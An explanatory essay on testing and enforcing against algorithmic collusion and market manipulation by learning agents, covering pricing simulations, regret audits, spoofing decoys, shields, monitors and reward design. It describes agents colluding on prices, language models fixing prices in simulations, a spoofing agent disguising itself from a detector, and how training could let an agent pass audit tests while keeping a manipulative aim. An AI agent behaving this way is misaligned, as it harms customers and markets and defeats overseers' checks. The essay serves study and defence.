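A seller with competitors usually can't keep its price high alone, because customers go to a cheaper rival. When two learning algorithms both end up charging high prices, an investigator therefore has to ask what keeps each from undercutting the other. A high price here is one above the competitive price, meaning the price at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own.

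### The forced price cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two sellers, each using Q-learning with its own profit as the only reward. Each period, both sellers chose one of 15 prices, ranging from below the competitive price to above the monopoly price (the one that maximizes their joint profit). Each algorithm observed only the two prices from the previous period, so it stored a value for each of the 15 prices in each of 225 possible situations, or 3,375 values in all. The algorithms could not communicate and started with no knowledge of demand. They chose prices at random at first and gradually stopped doing so. A session ended when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, typically after several hundred thousand periods or more.

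The researchers measured profit on a scale from 0% (competitive) to 100% (monopoly). They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each. Average profit was between 70% and 90%, and it was 85% in the combination they studied most closely. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't show what the algorithms have learned, so once a pair had settled, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and left the other alone. In the next period the rival cut its price too. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In over 95% of cases, the price war cost the first algorithm more than it had gained from the cut.

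For example, when both sellers had been charging 1.78, the rival's next price was about 1.54 (13% lower), almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. After a small cut, both prices fell further in the following period before recovering, which would not happen if the system were only drifting back to its resting point. Economists call this pattern punishment, and many use the word collusion only for high prices that depend on it.

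### What the price cut leaves open

The forced cut tests how the rival's frozen policy responds to being undercut. It doesn't establish why the first seller was charging a high price. To find that out, a tester could retrain the first seller against a rival that always charges the high price and so cannot retaliate. If the retrained seller undercuts this rival, the prospect of retaliation had kept the first seller's original price high.

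The two tests can give different results. Suppose two sellers share 20 customers a day. At equal prices, each sells 10 units. At different prices, the cheaper seller sells 18 and the other sells 2. The profit per unit is $1.00 at the high price, while at the low price it is $0.60 in one market and $0.50 in another.

| Daily profit | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the high price | $10.00 each | $10.00 each |
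| One undercuts the other | $10.80 for the cheaper seller, $2.00 for the other | $9.00 for the cheaper seller, $2.00 for the other |
| Both charge the low price | $6.00 each | $5.00 each |

In both markets, each seller charges the high price if yesterday's two prices were equal and the low price otherwise. If one seller is forced to cut its price on Monday, both therefore charge the low price on Tuesday and the high price on Wednesday. In the first market the cut gains $0.80 on Monday and loses $4.00 on Tuesday, but in the second it loses money on both days.

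Suppose a third pair of sellers, in the first market, always charge the high price because their training ended before they had properly tried the low one.

| Sellers | Rival's response to a forced cut | Seller retrained against a rival that always charges the high price |
|---|---|---|
| First market | Cuts its price for a day | Charges the low price |
| Second market | Cuts its price for a day | Charges the high price |
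| First market, poorly trained | None | Charges the low price |

The second pair look like colluders under the forced cut, but neither has any reason to undercut a high price, with or without retaliation. Their low prices on Tuesday are ordinary competition, since a seller facing a low price earns $5.00 by matching it and $2.00 otherwise. The tests disagree in the opposite direction on the third pair. Retraining changes the seller's price only because the new training was more thorough, since no retaliation was holding the price up. A tester can catch this by also retraining the seller, just as thoroughly, against its actual rival. The poorly trained seller would switch to the low price there too, while a seller from the first pair would keep the high one.

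The 2024 causal definition of intention gives the same results. If the rival's high price were guaranteed, a seller in the first pair would earn more by undercutting ($10.80 against $10.00), so it intends the rival's high price. A seller in the second pair would earn less by undercutting, so it doesn't intend that price. The poorly trained seller could earn more by undercutting even without the guarantee, so by the definition it intends nothing.

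Calvano and colleagues ran something close to the retraining test. They trained some algorithms that could not remember past prices, and so could not punish. Others gave little weight to future profit, and so had little to lose from a price war. Both kinds settled near the competitive price. When each period's profit counted for only 35% as much as the one before, the gain was 16%, and the coarse grid of prices alone could produce a gain of about 12%. This is good evidence that retaliation mattered in the main experiment. But the researchers changed both sellers at once, so the result can't isolate one seller's reason. The gain also rose slightly when they reduced the weight on future profit further. They suspect this altered the effective speed of learning, a side effect that any retraining test could have.

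### High prices from poor learning

Some researchers doubt that Q-learning reliably learns to collude. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a re-examination by den Boer and colleagues, who concluded that the 2020 simulations were not sufficient evidence that it does, and work by Abada and Lambin, who traced seemingly collusive prices to inadequate exploration. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain that algorithms like theirs do learn genuine collusion as long as they explore at random.

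Poor learning can raise prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Hansen and colleagues about two identical algorithms with no randomness. They always try the same price at the same moment, so neither observes what undercutting would earn. In the first market above, such a pair would compare $10.00 with $6.00 without ever observing the $10.80 from undercutting.

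*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports high prices from Q-learning algorithms that had no memory of earlier prices. The sellers mostly settled on 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Each algorithm misestimated values because it treated a rival that was still learning as a fixed part of the market. The memoryless algorithms of 2020 had stayed close to the competitive price, so the outcome seems to depend on details of training, such as how long the algorithms keep making random choices.

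### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that banning algorithms that retaliate and requiring the rest to learn properly may not be enough to prevent high prices. In their model, one of two sellers uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The other draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of what its rival does. Production costs nothing, every customer buys from the cheaper seller, and no price can exceed 1, so competition should push prices close to zero.

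Suppose the random seller draws every price between 0 and 1 equally often. If the learning seller charges p, it is the cheaper one with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.50. So it learns to charge 0.50 and earns an average of 0.25 a round. The random seller sells whenever it draws a price below 0.50, and earns an average of 0.125 a round. Customers pay 0.375 on average.

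The random seller can earn much more with another distribution, often picking very high prices and otherwise undercutting the learning seller. With 100 price levels, the learning seller ends up charging 0.98, each seller earns about 0.36 a round, and customers pay about 0.73. If the learning seller's algorithm meets a somewhat stricter standard, called *no swap regret*, neither seller can gain appreciably by switching to any other algorithm.

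Forcing a price cut would reveal nothing here, because the random seller never responds. The intervention test is more informative. If the learning seller were certain to charge 0.98, the random seller could earn 0.97 a round by always charging 0.97. A seller that had chosen its price distribution to maximize profit would then abandon that distribution, so it must have been using random prices to keep its rival's price up. A seller that picked prices at random out of ignorance would have had no such aim, though its customers would pay just as much.

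Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that collusion requires two participants, and the learning seller is only responding sensibly to the demand it faces. On this view, the random seller alone is behaving non-competitively, and regulators would have to act against such sellers whether they are manipulating the market or pricing carelessly. Aaron Roth, a co-author of the 2024 paper, is less sure what to prohibit. He points out in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* that a seller can have regret by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal.

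### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose an audit that asks whether a seller's prices could plausibly have come from an honest attempt to maximize profit against the market as it was. It measures *calibrated regret*, another name for swap regret. For each price the seller used, the auditor works out how much more it would have earned by replacing every use of that price with some other one:

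R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the price in round t, uₜ is the profit a given price would have earned in that round with rivals' prices unchanged, and σ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each price. The seller passes if R shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. When every seller in a market passes, prices end up competitive.

The audit resembles the intervention test because it holds rivals' prices fixed, and it requires no retraining. A seller in the first two-price market has a regret of $0.80 a day, because it could have undercut its rivals, while a seller in the second has none. The poorly trained seller also has a regret of $0.80, so the audit can't distinguish it from a colluder. Hartline and colleagues accept this. They argue that good learning algorithms are readily available, so the law can reasonably require sellers to use one.

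The auditor has to check each price separately. In an example from the 2024 paper, one seller can recognize customers who won't pay more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. Charging every customer the same price would not have earned the seller more, but replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have. A test that compares the seller's earnings only with those from the best single price would miss this.

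In every round, the seller has to record the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability its algorithm assigned to each possible price. The auditor uses these probabilities to estimate what other prices would have earned. For example, if the algorithm charges a low price in 1% of rounds, the auditor counts each of those rounds a hundred times. The auditor doesn't need the source code or the rivals' data.

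The original audit works only if the algorithm has some chance of choosing every price, so a seller might have to add occasional random prices. The 2025 version drops this requirement and makes the least favourable assumption about prices the seller never tried. Sales at an untried price can't exceed sales at a lower one, so the auditor uses sales at the next lower price the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought.

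The guarantees require about 170 billion rounds of data under the formula in the 2025 paper, assuming ten price levels up to $1, a tolerance of one cent of regret per round, 95% confidence and at least a 1% chance for each price in use. Fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the authors consider the method best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

A more serious weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. The seller passes if its regret is low at any cost the auditor considers plausible. In the first two-price market, suppose the auditor thinks each unit might cost ten cents more than it does. At that cost, undercutting would have earned 18 × $0.50 = $9.00, the same as the high price (10 × $0.90 = $9.00), so the colluding seller passes. The same happened with the memoryless Q-learning sellers. One had a true cost of 0.1 and an estimated regret of 0.012,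 but at a supposed cost of 0.3 its regret was 0.003. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor thought 0.3 was plausible.

The audit result also depends on what happened, regardless of what the seller was trying to do. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one passes if the competitive one comes up. In the market with the random seller, the learning seller would pass and the random seller would fail, whether or not the random seller had a plan.

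### Traders and language models

Similar behaviour appears in simulated financial markets. A trader with private information about an asset has to trade cautiously, because heavy trading moves the price and reveals the information. If several such traders all hold back, they share a larger profit, but each could gain by trading more. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that reinforcement learning traders kept their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". They identify two mechanisms. In one, the traders learn to watch the price and trade aggressively if it suggests that another trader has stopped holding back. In the other, the traders' learning is biased in the same way.

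Aaron Brown's Bloomberg column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) objected that collusion without agreement or intent is a contradiction. The objection is fair about agreement but less clearly so about intent, because the two mechanisms would probably give different results in an intervention test. A trader that holds back to avoid an aggressive response should trade more once that response is impossible, so by the causal definition it intends its rivals' restraint, unlike a trader that holds back because of a learning bias.

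Language models can produce anti-competitive results too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite two sets of experiments from 2024. Models fixed prices in one simulated market and divided another between themselves. A tester could run the intervention on a language model acting as a seller by stating in its prompt that the rival's price will stay high whatever happens, with a control prompt like the one suggested for GPT-4's explosives translation.

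### One seller's purpose and an agreement between two

These tests all concern what one seller's policy does, or why, so they suit predatory pricing, where one firm's purpose can decide the case. The dominant firm in the *AKZO* example has an average variable cost of €6 and an average total cost of €10. At €11 it sells 100 units a day and earns €500 before fixed costs. At €8 it sells 150 units and earns €300, but the rival gives up after 100 days, and the firm can then charge €14 and earn €1,200 a day.

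| Earnings over a year | Rival can be driven out | Rival always stays |
|---|---|---|
| Charge €11 throughout | €182,500 | €182,500 |
| Charge €8, then €14 if the rival leaves | €348,000 | €109,500 |

A pricing agent whose only aim is profit charges €8 in the ordinary market and €11 when retrained in a market where the rival always stays. This result is directly relevant to what an authority has to prove when a price falls between the two measures of cost, at least if the law attributes the agent's aim to the firm. The tester needs a good model of when the rival would leave, but doesn't have to know what the rival was thinking.

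A high price that two sellers maintain together is harder to attribute to either of them. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before the new pairs learned to coordinate. Someone who tested one of these policies against an unfamiliar rival could easily conclude it was harmless.

Even a test of both sellers in their own market would not detect the agreement that a cartel rule requires. Two owners who agreed to charge the high price could program it as a fixed number. Their software would then behave exactly like the poorly trained pair's, so only evidence about the owners could distinguish the two cases.

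## From a test to enforcement

A regulator with a good test for intent would still have to decide when to apply it. It could test when a firm chooses what to reward, while the policy trains, in an audit before release, while the agent trades, or after the agent has done harm. Testing while the agent trades would let a program stop a manipulative order before it reached the exchange, but the agent's purpose is hardest to establish at that stage.

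### Shields and normative supervisors

A shield is a program that checks each action a policy chooses and blocks any that could break a formal rule. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, which can express statements such as "this never happens". A program then uses the rule and a simplified model of the environment to compute the states from which the agent can still be guaranteed to keep the rule. The shield blocks any action that might lead out of those states.

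Suppose an agent is not allowed to own more than 500 shares. It owns 300 and has an order waiting to buy 150. The shield would block an order to buy another 100, because the agent would own 550 if both orders were filled. Trading agents also act on slightly outdated data, which *Towards Responsible AI* addresses with shields that allow for delayed observations.

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) argues that temporal logic suits simple safety limits better than legal rules, which have exceptions and depend on definitions. For example, drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. A program applying this rule also needs a definition of "safe" and a statement that turning right counts as proceeding.

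A *normative supervisor* checks actions against a set of such norms. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built one for Pac-Man in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Before each move, it translates the norms and the state of the game into a logic designed for rules with exceptions. A theorem prover determines which moves the norms forbid, and the trained policy picks the best remaining move. If every move breaks a norm, the supervisor recommends the "lesser evil" and saves a report.

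The researchers forbade Pac-Man to eat ghosts, which normally earns points. A policy that had learned to hunt ghosts ate about 1.7 per game on its own, but none in 100 games under the supervisor. Its average score fell from 1,503.5 to 1,211.67. When they forbade only the blue ghost, a few violations remained. In one type of violation, Pac-Man reached the ghost and the pellet that makes ghosts edible at the same moment. The ghost was not yet edible when the policy chose the move, so the norm did not apply. The researchers used the reports to find four dangerous places in the maze, and adding a norm against entering them eliminated the violations.

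A trading firm could similarly write a norm that posting a large buy order counts as spoofing if the agent has shares to sell, with an exception for market makers. It could revise the norm later without retraining the agent. But the supervisor can check only facts in its description of the current state, which doesn't include whether the agent would welcome a trade. The firm would therefore have to decide in advance which agents are market makers.

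Norms can also shape the policy during training. Neufeld used the supervisor's judgements to punish forbidden actions, which requires a list of what is true in each state but no model of the environment. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extended a related method to neural networks. They describe each norm by what would violate it, such as selling while a large buy order stands. They penalise violations because an agent rewarded for compliance may prolong a run to collect more rewards. Makarova and Abbas instead restrict the policy updates.

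All these methods assess an action, a run or the probability of an event, but none compares the agent's conduct with what it would have done if it had no reason to move the price.

### Intent as a property of several runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes requirements that apply to each run of a system from those that apply to a set of runs. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a *trace property* because it can be checked one run at a time. A limit on the average response time over all runs is a *hyperproperty*. A slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough, so the limit can't be checked one run at a time. Formally, a trace property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs.

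Counterfactual intent is a hyperproperty in this sense. To establish that the decoy agent posted its order to raise the price, an investigator has to compare the recorded run with one where the price would have risen anyway.

The exchange's record alone is not enough to establish intent. Suppose the market maker also sells 100 shares for a client whenever its buy order stands, and the client keeps the proceeds. The exchange now records the same buy order, sale and withdrawal for both agents, and each outcome is as likely for one agent as for the other. But the decoy agent posts the order to raise the price, while the market maker posts it to buy shares.

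A longer record would not help, because even the complete set of runs from the ordinary market is the same for both agents. The investigator also needs runs from changed markets, and either retrained policies or figures for what each agent gains.

A monitor that only observes a system has difficulty with many hyperproperties. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, give the example of a rule that every run must have a different run that matches it in some respect. The monitor can never report a violation, because a later run might supply the missing match, and it can never confirm compliance, because a later run might have no match. Intent is even harder to establish by observation, because it depends on a comparison run that the ordinary market will never produce.

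Storage is a problem too. According to *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), the monitor has to keep the runs it has already examined and check the growing set repeatedly. A rule that compared every pair of Coscia's 450,000 large orders would require about 100 billion comparisons.

### What a monitor could compute with a market model

A monitor can construct the missing runs if it is given a way to do so, which Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025) call a *generator* in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*. In one of their examples, a security rule requires every run to look to outsiders like some run that began in a non-secret state. The monitor uses the generator to produce every candidate instead of waiting for a match, and reports a violation if none fits. The report is reliable only if the generator covers every run that the system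 could produce.

For a trading agent, the generator would be a market model. With that model and the frozen policy, a monitor could check whether the agent is already committed to withdrawing its order. If the monitor also had information on how the agent makes money, it could apply the causal definition of intention. For each order, it would simulate the agent's actual choice, then simulate a plain sale with the same random events and the price rise imposed.

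In the decoy example, the plain sale then earns $1 more on average. The difference is $10 in one case out of ten and zero in the rest, so the monitor needs about 140 pairs of simulated runs to estimate it to within 50 cents with 95% confidence. Checking 450,000 orders for one outcome and one alternative policy would take 63 million pairs. Testing every combination of ten outcomes would take about 64 billion.

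A large firm could perhaps do this, but not in the two-thirds of a second that one of Coscia's rounds took. Checking a sample of orders overnight would be more realistic. This would lose little if the policy is frozen, because a frozen policy treats the same inputs the same way every time.

The market model may be a bigger obstacle than the computation. Comparing expected gains requires the right probabilities and the right list of possible runs, and nobody can be sure of either in a real market. Stucki and colleagues let their monitors return an inconclusive verdict when the analysis of the system is too imprecise. A trading monitor should do the same when plausible market models lead to different verdicts.

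### Order size and time to cancellation

A monitor that has only order records must rely on proxies, which are observable features that tend to accompany spoofing, such as large orders and quick cancellations. It can flag an honest order or miss a manipulative one.

The evidence from Coscia's trial gives a rough idea of both. A rule that flagged every large order lasting a second or less would have caught more than 99% of his, but also 35% of other high-frequency traders'. (Some of the other traders' orders may have ended in a trade, so a rule limited to cancellations would probably flag fewer.) If these rates held in a market where one large order in a hundred was a decoy, only about 3% of the flagged orders would be decoys.

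This rule would also miss a larger share of decoys once agents trained under it. Waiting longer before withdrawing the decoy makes it more likely that somebody sells to it. If that probability is q, the decoy earns 4 − 10q dollars. An agent that had to wait until q reached 20% would still earn $2 per sale, and none of its decoys would be flagged. A limit on size has the same weakness, since the small decoy described earlier earns $2.40.

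One agent can also post the decoy while another sells the shares. Kurshan and colleagues suggest that firms run detectors on the combined orders of all their agents to find such schemes. Even a detector that examines sequences of orders, like Byrd's recognizer, can't distinguish between two agents whose records are identical.

An exchange could turn the proxy into a rule and require every large order to stand for a minimum time. If q were above 40% by then, the decoy would lose money and a retrained agent would stop using it. The exchange wouldn't have to prove anybody's purpose. But the market maker could no longer withdraw its orders when bad news arrived, so it would sometimes buy shares at a loss and might post fewer orders.

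### Removing the reward for moving the price

A firm can also try to prevent the aim from forming. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of an environment *delicate* if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. One of their examples is the market price of an asset, which may be illegal to influence deliberately.

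Their solution is to calculate the reward as if the agent had not affected the delicate variable. Let Z be that variable, a the agent's action and ā a default action. The agent then maximizes

U(a, Z_ā),

the utility of action a when Z has the value it would have had under ā. In the decoy example, Z is the price rise and the default is a plain sale, so the decoy is worth −$1 and the agent sells plainly. The market maker still expects $1 from its order, so the change doesn't discourage honest trading of that kind.

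In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets a reward of 10, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round and gets 1. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the second agent takes the short path. A trading agent with this kind of objective could likewise profit from a price rise that it did not cause.

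The method has a serious drawback when ordinary trading also moves prices. Suppose an agent has to sell 1,000 shares. Selling them all at once pushes the price down and loses $100. Selling them in ten lots loses only $20 but adds $10 in fees.

| Method of sale | Loss from lower price | Extra fees | Actual cost | Cost under the path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
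| Ten lots | $20 | $10 | $30 | $10 |

The objective ignores the agent's effect on the price, which removes the reward for pushing the price up but also the reason to avoid pushing it down. The agent therefore sells everything at once, which costs its owner an extra $70 and disturbs the market more.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that an agent is unlikely to harm it without trying. They tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Ordinary trades also move prices, so prices are probably not stable in this sense.

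A firm could remove the effect of waiting orders on the price but keep the effect of completed trades. The agent would then sell in lots and still have no reason to post a decoy. But it could still learn to manipulate prices through its trades, as Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent did. The firm would also have to separate the two effects, and Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't do this for effects that unfold over more than one step. The firm would therefore need a simulator and would depend on its assumptions.

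### Keeping audit tests out of training

A fixed test covers how a policy behaves in certain situations. If a firm trains the policy to pass, the training may change the policy's behaviour in those situations and leave its aim intact everywhere else.

Suppose the decoy agent has an input that reports how often prices respond to large orders, and an auditor sets it to zero to see whether the agent stops posting. The firm knows about the test, so it simulates such a market in 1% of training sales and penalizes the agent for stopping. An agent that posts the decoy every time loses $1 in the simulated test and earns $3 otherwise, for an average of

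0.99 × $3.00 − 0.01 × $1.00 = $2.96.

Stopping during the test would raise the average by only one cent, so even a small penalty makes carrying on worthwhile. The trained agent passes by imitating the market maker and keeps profiting from decoys in the ordinary market. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it. An auditor who set the input to 10% might still catch the agent, because the firm did not train it on that value.

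Choosing among finished policies can have the same effect as training one to pass the test. Suppose a test misses 10% of manipulative policies, and a firm submits 20 such policies with independent results. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An auditor should therefore count failed submissions as well as successful ones.

The auditor should therefore keep its simulators and test values away from developers, and replace any whose results have influenced a later version. This secrecy conflicts with a firm's reasonable wish to know why its agent failed. The auditor can explain the failure, but should then stop using that test.

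A detector that keeps learning is harder to evade than a fixed one. The spoofing agent that learned to disguise itself as a market maker was trained against a second model that was learning to detect it. Kurshan and colleagues report that the agent could eventually avoid detection only by becoming an honest market maker. This is encouraging, but if the detector received only order records, it could check whether the orders looked honest but not why the agent placed them.

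### Investigating after harm

After harm has occurred, an investigator knows which orders matter and can analyze each one much more thoroughly. They could apply the causal definitions, or calculate a score such as the intention quotient from the recorded states. Either method requires the exact policy that placed the orders, along with its inputs, reward function and training records. A firm that retrains its agent every night may have overwritten all of these, so a regulator would have to require firms to keep them.

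The investigator must also specify what would have happened otherwise. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, evaluate counterfactual claims by examining the runs most similar to the recorded one. They point out that two alternatives may differ from the recorded run in ways that can't be ranked. If the agent had not posted its standard decoy, it might have sold without one or posted a smaller one. The price would have stayed flat without a decoy, but might have risen with a smaller one. The investigator should use the sale without a decoy for the comparison, because it is the lawful alternative.

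| Enforcement point | Definition or rule it can use | Access needed | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of the objective | No path from the agent's decision through the price to its reward | Reward function and a market simulator | The agent still moves the price as a side effect, perhaps more than before |
| Training | Norms that describe forbidden actions or runs | Training process and labels for each state | The policy learns to satisfy the norm without losing the aim |
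| Audit before release | Direct intent, by calculation or retraining; commitment to cancel | Frozen policy, reward function, training setup and several simulators | The market model is wrong, or the firm has trained the policy to pass |
| While the agent trades | Formal rules enforced by shields and supervisors; proxies such as order size | Order records and the agent's current state | The monitor flags honest orders and misses decoys adapted to the rule |
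| After harm | Direct, oblique or ulterior intent for particular orders | Preserved policy, inputs and training records, with a model of the market at the time | Missing records or a wrong model lead to the wrong comparison |
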